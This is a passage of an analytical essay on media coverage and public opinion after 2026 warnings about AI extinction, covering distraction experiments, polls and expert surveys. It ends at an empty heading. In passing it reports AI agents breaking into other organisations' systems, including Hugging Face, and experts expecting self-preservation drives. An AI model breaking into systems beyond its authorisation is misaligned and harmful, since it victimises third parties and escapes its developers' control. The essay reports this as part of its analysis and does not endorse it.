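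Coxon had less to gain than most insiders. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay six months to own their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit from excitement about AI in general. But he also wrote publicly that many people at OpenAI haven't grasped the stakes, which seems unlikely to promote those shares.

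The warnings also created problems for the companies. Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for controlling the AI it hoped to build. Both companies will have to describe their risks to investors in the filings American law requires before a share sale, and Nolan suggested that these may include existential risks. Coxon urged the companies' researchers to reconsider their work. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow AI development. It's hard to see why a marketing department would choose this message over a safer one, although companies sometimes accept bad publicity for a larger gain.

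OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated how their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A company that only wanted to look dangerous would have no reason to delay itself in a race, so the pauses suggest that both companies took the danger seriously, though not enough to stop. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, before Coxon resigned, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

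On this evidence, a deliberate stunt is unlikely. Serazio's version could still be true, because he is describing an effect that no one need have planned. But he doesn't measure that effect, for example by checking whether investors or customers became keener on AI after a warning. His own research gives some reason to doubt it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. If companies thought that fear sold AI to customers, one might expect to find it in their advertisements. Fear could still work on investors, who look for other things. Carissa Véliz, who doubts that anyone can predict extinction, told The Irish Times that the warnings might be marketing "for some" people and "at least in part", and no one has established much more than that.

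### Whether somebody organised it

Other critics suspected that campaigners had planned the resignation. Parker Thayer, a researcher at the Capital Research Center, described the thread as the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Townhall gathered the evidence:

- The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive interview with a junior researcher whom nobody had heard of.
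- Three campaigners on AI risk reposted the thread within fifteen minutes. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2027*.
- The fourteenth person to repost it, Max Nadeau, works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, one of Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropic organisations.
- In 2022 Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from another of them, Good Ventures. Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic.

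On Fox News, Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he replied, "Not at all." But on CNN he said he had drafted the thread with a friend in a shared document and asked some friends to repost it so that it might go "a bit viral", in Infobae's account. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had decided by himself to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statements. He may have understood Baier's "third parties" to mean organisations, but viewers who heard only his answer on Fox would have got the wrong impression.

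Coxon planned the announcement and had help with it, but nobody has produced evidence that a campaign group recruited him, paid him to resign or told him what to write. A scholarship four years earlier shows that he had ties to effective altruism's donors, as many people in AI do. Campaigners may have reposted the thread quickly because they knew it was coming, though people who follow the subject all day could also have found it that fast. A simpler explanation for his opinions is that he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and spent part of his twenties among rationalists in London. Former colleagues didn't remember him as particularly outspoken about safety, which fits a late change of mind better than a long-prepared role, though somebody could also have approached him late.

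Townhall also reported that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic. This claim came from a writer on X who had studied a photograph from a July conference. Coxon told Axios he had been there four months, which agrees with his statement that he left two months before his shares would have vested. The difference hardly affects the allegation, since a person could join a campaign after either period. Either way, his short time at Anthropic limits what he could know about the company. NPR's description of him as "a safety researcher" was generous, because he had arranged to move from pretraining to safety research only a week before he resigned.

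Some of the theories about Coxon's motives conflict. If he was secretly advertising AI, it is strange that he partnered with campaigners who want to regulate it "into oblivion". Some of his critics reconcile the two by claiming that the biggest companies want global rules that would keep smaller competitors out, the charge Sacks made against Anthropic in 2025. That is possible, but Coxon wanted to slow the leading companies in particular, and a ban on improving models' capabilities would affect them first.

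### The politicians' replies

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but doubted his claims about the future, and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang had an interest in the AI race continuing. The heads of the leading AI companies may likewise have an interest in agreeing on rules.

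When a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI, he answered, "I don't have any." He said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. China dismissed the American executives' worries as "fearmongering", according to the Wall Street Journal. Neither Trump nor China addressed the reasons Coxon or Hubinger had given. China's response was the bigger setback for Coxon's proposals, because he thought only international cooperation could prevent an arms race between countries.

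After Coxon's thread, members of both American parties called for hearings or a pause in AI research. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill the week before Coxon resigned. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced models until a new regulator had written safety rules. On 29 September Trump met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House.

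AI was a central issue in November's midterm elections before most voters could have heard of Coxon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed this to worries about electricity bills and jobs, and to anger at new data centres. The Democrats won a majority, and Sanders soon asked it to pass a moratorium on data centres, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A voter angry about a power bill might support the moratorium without having thought about extinction, so the result is poor evidence that Coxon's warning influenced votes.

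### Alexandr Wang's warning

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on social media that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people's actions over the next year would have great consequences. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he was implicitly responding to a mathematician at Anthropic who believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Nobody had yet verified the proof. Wang expected coming models to automate AI research and improve themselves, and warned that people could lose control of the result. He also strongly believed that a good future was possible if the whole industry left what he called the "default path".

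Two months earlier, Meta had not been among the companies whose staff made the news. Wang was far more senior than Coxon, but also much vaguer. The statistician Will Fithian agreed with the main point of Wang's post but noted that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while America negotiated with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise, writing, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She thought the danger came from the people who control the software.

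Campaigners had marched against AI extinction in London the day before Wang's post. Representative Yassamin Ansari used the post to demand action before 2027 and asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress. Common Dreams reported all this, though without mentioning Coxon. The subject had therefore outlasted the week of his television interviews, at least in outlets with an interest in it. Ball and Serazio were still writing about Coxon in October. These few later articles don't show whether newspapers in general kept up their coverage.

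Journalists had meanwhile begun to examine their own work. On 22 September, the day after an Irish Times columnist misreported the 10% figure, Linehan (2026) complained in a media column for the same paper, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that coverage of the debate "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". In November, Fithian made the related complaint that it was "long past time" for public debate to stop taking its cues from the AI industry. Ball had reached the same conclusion, though he thinks the industry's story about extinction is wrong and Fithian fears it may be right.

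## What studies of coverage and its readers have found

Linehan, Fithian and Ball judged the coverage of AI from the articles and broadcasts they happened to see. Others use the same kind of evidence to make larger claims, such as that doom dominates news about AI or makes the public forget the harm AI already does. Researchers have tested both claims through content analyses, in which they code many articles by fixed rules and count what they find, and survey experiments, in which they show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. Pollsters have also asked thousands of people whether AI will destroy humanity, and the press has reported the answers as news.

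### How much of the news is about doom

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, wrote in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024) that many computer scientists in the industry complain in private that reporters are obsessed with "killer robots". He argues that the research shows nearly the opposite. A 2018 study of British coverage, led by J. Scott Brennen at the institute, found that nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned a company's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. New Lines Magazine reports that 12% of British articles about AI mentioned Musk, a figure that seems to come from the same research. Those mentions weren't necessarily about his warnings, because he was also in the news as the head of Tesla.

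Nielsen was partly summarising his own institute's work, but other researchers reached similar conclusions. A Canadian team found that reporters treated AI more as business news than as science and seldom quoted critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 studies and found that most described favourable coverage that emphasised economics.

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz used keywords and measures of sentiment to analyse 30 years of articles in the New York Times. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports that they found growing concern about losing control of AI, as well as hope for benefits in fields such as healthcare. The tone was still positive overall. However, the New York Times can't represent the whole press, and it was also the main source for several other large studies.

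Most of this work predates ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India, and took from them 49,120 sentences about AI. A program labelled each sentence with the kinds of situation it described. For example, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" describes a warning, with the artists as the speakers. The researchers then compared how often each kind of situation occurred in the two periods, and two people classified samples of the sentences by hand.

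Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage of AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's launch. Reporters also paid more attention to experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger. This is good evidence that the tone darkened, but it doesn't show how much of the change concerned extinction, because fraud and job losses are dangers too. ChatGPT may not have been the only cause, since the period studied after the launch ran until 31 May 2023 and included the pause letter, Yudkowsky's essay in Time and Hinton's departure from Google. The researchers don't claim to separate the effects of such events.

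*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more directly at which dangers reporters write about. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify articles that described effects of AI and then summarise the harmful effects. On a test set of 300 articles, the model's choices agreed fairly well with a researcher's (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The study found 47,731 harmful effects in six categories, listed here from most to least common: societal, legal and rights-related, content safety, cognitive, existential and environmental risks.

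Existential risk therefore came fifth out of six. The model found harmful effects of any kind in only 16,312 articles, or 38% of the total. The sample is missing about three quarters of the articles the researchers wanted, many of which were behind paywalls.

The ranking also depends on how researchers draw the categories. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team analysed 31,252 articles from six countries using a different list of risks. Environmental harm had come last in the first study, but the new list combined it with socioeconomic harm, and the combined category came first. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious users of AI, and left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm, so losing control of AI was not the main subject for either side. The second study doesn't independently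 confirm the first, because its articles came from the same database and period.

These counts give little support to the belief that doom dominates the news, at least up to October 2024. But they weight every article equally, so Time's 2023 cover about the end of humanity would count no more than a short report on a new chatbot for insurance customers. Frightening articles may also attract more readers, as one Guardian writer found with his own. Catastrophe could therefore make up a much larger share of what people read than of what reporters write, but none of these researchers measured reading.

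An average over almost three years also hides short bursts of coverage, and none of the data extend to the burst in September 2026. Anthis and colleagues published their study in October 2026 and drew on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, but their material ends in 2024. They found that whether to slow down or speed up AI development was already one of the main debates. Existential risk might well rank higher than fifth if the 27-country study were repeated on articles from the autumn of 2026.

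Nielsen also complains that reporters often take the industry's claims about future AI at face value, and this applies to warnings as much as to promises. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at his figure of more than 10%. When CNN asked Coxon to explain how extinction could happen, he cited the Hugging Face attack, and Ball thinks CNN should then have asked, "so that's it?"

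### The distraction claim at its strongest

Ball mainly argues that the press and politicians should be discussing fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, copyright infringement and deepfakes that undermine elections. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who says that talk of existential threats can create a "convenient smokescreen" for real dangers whether or not anyone intends it.

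On the same day, Lennard (2026) made a similar argument in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She found the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing on both sides of American politics. The warnings also followed a summer in which AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, which is another explanation for the timing.

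The strongest version of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms doesn't assume that anyone intends to distract. On this account, news space and readers' time are limited, and editors give extinction more space than a biased hiring program because it is more frightening. Readers come to think of AI's danger as something machines will do in the future, and they put less pressure on companies over what people are doing with AI now. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial.

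Part of this claim is easy to test. If it is right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about present harms.

### Three experiments on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political views.

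Each experiment had four groups of participants. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. The rewriting made the comparison fairer, but it also removed much of what people dislike about the coverage, such as lurid wording and Terminator pictures.

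The participants then rated possible dangers and benefits of AI. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They used the answers as a measure of AI's perceived "capability", but came to suspect that the question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its importance. In the later experiments, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

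The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating, compared with the control group. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass that test by luck (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so the table gives P values adjusted for the number of tests.

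| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
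| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The effect was modest, but participants had read only a few sentences. If the headlines had distracted them from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Instead, six of the seven ratings rose, though only one increase was statistically significant. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms.

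The exception, and the best evidence for distraction, came from the second experiment. People who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, did not find the same effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that its result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

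The article's title is therefore slightly too confident. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. A clearer result was that participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whatever they had read.

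### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, but the distraction claim is largely about attention. By asking everyone to rate present harms, they reminded people of those harms, which critics say the news fails to do. A person can be very worried about biased software when a researcher mentions it and not think about it for the rest of the year. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments didn't test the effect of reading about extinction every week.

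Ranking dangers would be a better test than rating them separately, because putting one danger higher means putting another lower. Hoes and Gilardi included ranking tasks, but the effects they report in the article are for separate ratings.

A survey of readers also can't show how editors use their space, how foundations divide their money or how lawmakers spend their time. Because all three are limited, one subject can displace another even if public concern doesn't change. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence that individuals aren't simply distracted, but doesn't take it to settle the question for institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

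Polls offer some evidence from outside the laboratory on whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. In September 2026 about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to an Associated Press poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. About 60% of voters wanted limits on new data centres. Warnings of extinction also spread during that year, so they don't seem to have displaced these voters' concern about a present harm, though it might have grown faster without them.

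### Which warnings move people

Campaigners need people to act on their concern about a danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public to demand stricter rules for AI. They say they were themselves "moved to action" by early warnings of mortal danger, and their result is more credible because it went against the message that had persuaded them. But it also supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on everyday worries, so another team without a campaign to plan should repeat the test.

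Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to information that relates to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but a message test can't show why a message failed.

They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for their argument, because it reminded viewers of death on an enormous scale and still affected opinion and policy. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people could remember the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, the response to warnings about AI may also depend on events. The test took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned, so warnings about existential risk might do better if tested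 now.

Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 extinction statement and the pause letter. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to AI. The timing fits the view that people respond most to harms they can imagine in their own families, though it doesn't prove that those stories caused the searches.

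These results make the distraction claim less plausible as a claim about the public. A message that moves so few people is unlikely to draw many away from worries about their jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues propose using those worries to build support for rules that would also reduce AI's other risks, which is nearly the reverse of distraction.

People who find an argument about AI risk convincing may not become more afraid. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls with about 570 participants in all. The organisation asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the first poll, people lowered their estimates much more often than they raised them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. Those people probably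 didn't hold their first estimates very firmly. Perhaps they had made a vague guess, and the argument gave them something specific to doubt.

### What a poll on extinction measures

The best-known poll on the subject appeared in Politico in September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Coxon had resigned publicly days earlier, and Amodei had called for a slowdown the day before the survey began. In the poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one. Interia's Polish report *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* says another 15% thought the risk very small and 7% thought there was none. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

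Politico added the first three groups together and wrote that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The sum is correct, but people can mean very different things by "moderate risk". Someone who puts the probability at 5%, the median answer of AI researchers in 2023, might call that moderate because the outcome would be so terrible, or very small because it probably won't happen. The 63% therefore combines the 17% who clearly expected extinction with others who may think it unlikely.

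Some retellings made the result more alarming. Interia wrote that 63% saw a "serious" threat, though the largest of the three groups had chosen "moderate". Landymore (2026) went further with the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, since a person can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported the three answers separately and added that majority opinion isn't "a good proxy for reality" on this subject.

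The poll's other answers are also a reason for caution. About 48% favoured a pause in AI development, and 31% wanted development to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least about 15% of the sample saw such a risk but didn't favour a pause. Some of them may think a pause would fail or would help China. Others may not have meant much by "moderate".

Earlier polls show how much answers depend on the question. Android Central reported that most of the 1,770 American adults interviewed by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) in October 2025 thought AI might one day destroy humanity. The following summer, the magazine The Argument asked registered voters about extinction, and Jain (2026) presented the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In 2023, YouGov had asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race",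 and in another survey it asked about "a technology" instead of AI.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, another survey | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether AI might one day destroy humanity | Most agreed |
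| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% said at least moderate |

In the two YouGov surveys, fewer people were concerned about a technology ending the human race than about AI doing so. This is odd because AI is a technology, so anyone who worries about AI should also worry about the broader danger. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, or the word "AI" may bring a particular fear to mind. "Concern" is also ambiguous, since a person might be concerned because extinction seems likely or because it would be dreadful, however unlikely.

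In The Argument's poll, the share who called extinction likely was less than half the share who saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's. But the questions differed, and one poll covered registered voters while the other covered all adults, so the gap doesn't show that fear more than doubled over the summer. Nobody seems to have put the same question to similar samples just before and just after Coxon's resignation, so the polls can't show whether he changed anyone's mind. Landymore concluded that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". Only 26% called the leaders' warnings a marketing stunt, but people who reject that explanation don't necessarily believe the warnings, and many had been worried long before September.

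People can also agree with an alarming statement without worrying much about it. Jain reports that just 6% of voters in The Argument's poll listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. The headline's claim that they "don't care" is too harsh, since voters could name only two issues and may care about others. Still, someone who firmly expected AI to kill their family would be likely to name it, unless they thought the danger distant or politics useless. Gizmodo reports that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in another poll, although it had risen faster than any other over the past year.

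Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give another reason to doubt that people picture extinction when they answer such questions. Participants thought an existential catastrophe, if it happened, would have about as much impact as the present harms on the list. People seriously imagining the end of humanity would presumably have rated it worse than misinformation and job losses. Participants may have found the catastrophe too unreal to think through, or they may have given everything a high score.

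The polls still have some value. Similar shares of Republicans and Democrats gave the most alarmed answers in Politico's poll, and several differently worded polls found that large minorities or majorities were worried. A more robust finding is that many Americans want AI to develop more slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

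The Associated Press also spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He then mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. He might give any of several answers if asked to rate the risk that AI will destroy humanity. "I don't know where it's going to land," he said.

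## Effects on researchers, lawmakers and campaigners

AI researchers may also know the argument that AI could cause human extinction mainly secondhand. Most of them work on other problems and have no professional reason to read Bostrom. If they too picture the Terminator, the coverage has influenced the people reporters ask to judge the argument. Critics and campaigners also blame the coverage, or the warnings themselves, for making the subject embarrassing to study, diverting money and lawmakers' time, and provoking violence. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

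### What AI experts know about the argument

Severin Field e-mailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), and 111 replied. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Field defined an expert as anyone with graduate coursework or a year's professional experience in machine learning.

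He asked how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows six of the eight.

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (the goal Yudkowsky proposed for a superintelligence) | 77% |
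| Empirical risk minimization (choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (a way to represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another) | 41% |

Nearly two-thirds of the respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, which matters because Bostrom's argument depends on it. But about two-fifths knew as little about each of the last two concepts, which come from their own field. Part of the gap is probably due to specialisation rather than attitudes to AI risk.

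Field's abstract exaggerates the gap by giving 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well, so a reporter who read only the abstract would repeat the mistake.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls the link between knowledge and concern strong, but this correlation was only −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, so knowledge of the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the concept that well, so the 15% represents about four of them.

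The roughly ten safety researchers also affect these comparisons. They know the terms from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety that also funded Field's survey.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. He gave each respondent one of four texts to read, including an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell and a Wired article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, Russell's explanation should have made more difference, although the texts were short and only 87 people got past them to the final third of the survey. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close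 to what instrumental convergence predicts, so people may know the idea without knowing its name.

Field's only suggestion about the press is that experts may have missed the technical arguments because public discussion often presents "cartoonish versions" such as the Terminator. He didn't ask respondents where they had learned about AI risk, so his survey provides almost no evidence that the press was the cause. Another possible explanation is that their university courses left the subject out. One respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". That person may have been correcting the film version, or may have thought that safety researchers believe it. To find out how many experts wrongly think researchers believe it, a survey would have to ask them to explain the argument in their own words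 and say where they first met it.

### Whether researchers avoid the subject

The evidence for stigma is weaker still, because it consists mostly of worries about what other people might think. The LessWrong wiki's editors feared that Roko's basilisk would put off conventional computer scientists, but they didn't identify anyone it had put off. Some effective altruists complain that the press portrays them as strange so that readers can dismiss their arguments without considering them. Others reply that many of their views really are unusual, and that they should choose carefully which ones to defend in public.

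Field's respondents showed little contempt for the subject. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But they answered privately, and a researcher who respects the subject may still avoid mentioning it to colleagues or in a grant application. People who found the subject ridiculous may also have ignored Field's e-mail.

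Hinton and Bengio spoke openly about extinction in 2023, after years of press coverage illustrated with Terminator pictures. Both were already famous, so their example doesn't show that a doctoral student could have done the same without harming their career. Stigma may have discouraged some researchers, particularly junior ones in earlier years, but nobody has measured how many changed their plans because of it.

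### Whether existential risk took money and laws from other problems

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts readers from present harms, but many critics worry more that it distracts governments and foundations. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of this argument, such talk supposedly attracts investment to AI, lets executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn those discussions towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Together, these effects would leave less attention for present harms.

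Swoboda and colleagues doubt each step. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have dominated policy discussions in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

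Newsom's veto helps their case less than it seems, because legislators had already debated and passed the bill, and critics are complaining about how lawmakers spend their time. President Biden's 2023 executive order is a better example, because it addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses after months of publicity about extinction.

Funding for work on present harms also held up in 2023. In August the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The foundation's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, however, so some of these decisions may predate the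 warnings.

The evidence from Google searches is mixed. In a simple statistical model of searches from January 2022 onwards, more interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright and more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. The model showed no clear effect for most of the other topics. Interest in copyright still rose overall during 2023. The model is weak evidence because a major news story about AI can increase several kinds of search at once, or replace one with another.

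The British summit on AI safety in November 2023 is the best example of concern about extinction displacing attention to present harms. Three of its four discussions about risks concerned dangers related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but a government can also use it as an excuse to neglect those harms.

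The people who assembled this evidence have their own sympathies. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, and the figures on searches and grants come from an AI governance researcher who admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction. Even so, Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be "some" distraction. For example, removing racist material from training data would help with present harms but might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small staff may have to choose between the two goals.

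Critics can also reply that the most important effects leave no record, since nobody can count the hearings on biased hiring software that a committee would have held if extinction hadn't been in the news. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues more broadly that visions of catastrophe paralyse efforts to deal with real harms. Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix compare the fear of AI to what the sociologist Stanley Cohen called a moral panic. In Cohen's account, the press exaggerates a small incident, public figures condemn the people involved, usually a marginalised group, as a threat to society, and the authorities introduce controls that often outlast the alarm. Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic is "inverted", because executives spread fear of their own products while asking for money, energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build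 those products before China does.

The comparison assumes that the fear is out of proportion to the danger, which is what the two sides disagree about. Some of the authors' own examples also count against the charge of paralysis. They report that San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction. These governments acted on a present harm while warnings of extinction were spreading.

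On this evidence, concern about existential risk has probably not displaced much work on present harms. It may have displaced a little, which would be hard to detect. Researchers could check by comparing the hours legislatures spent on each subject before and after the 2023 warnings, which would at least measure time instead of opinion.

### The attack at Sam Altman's home

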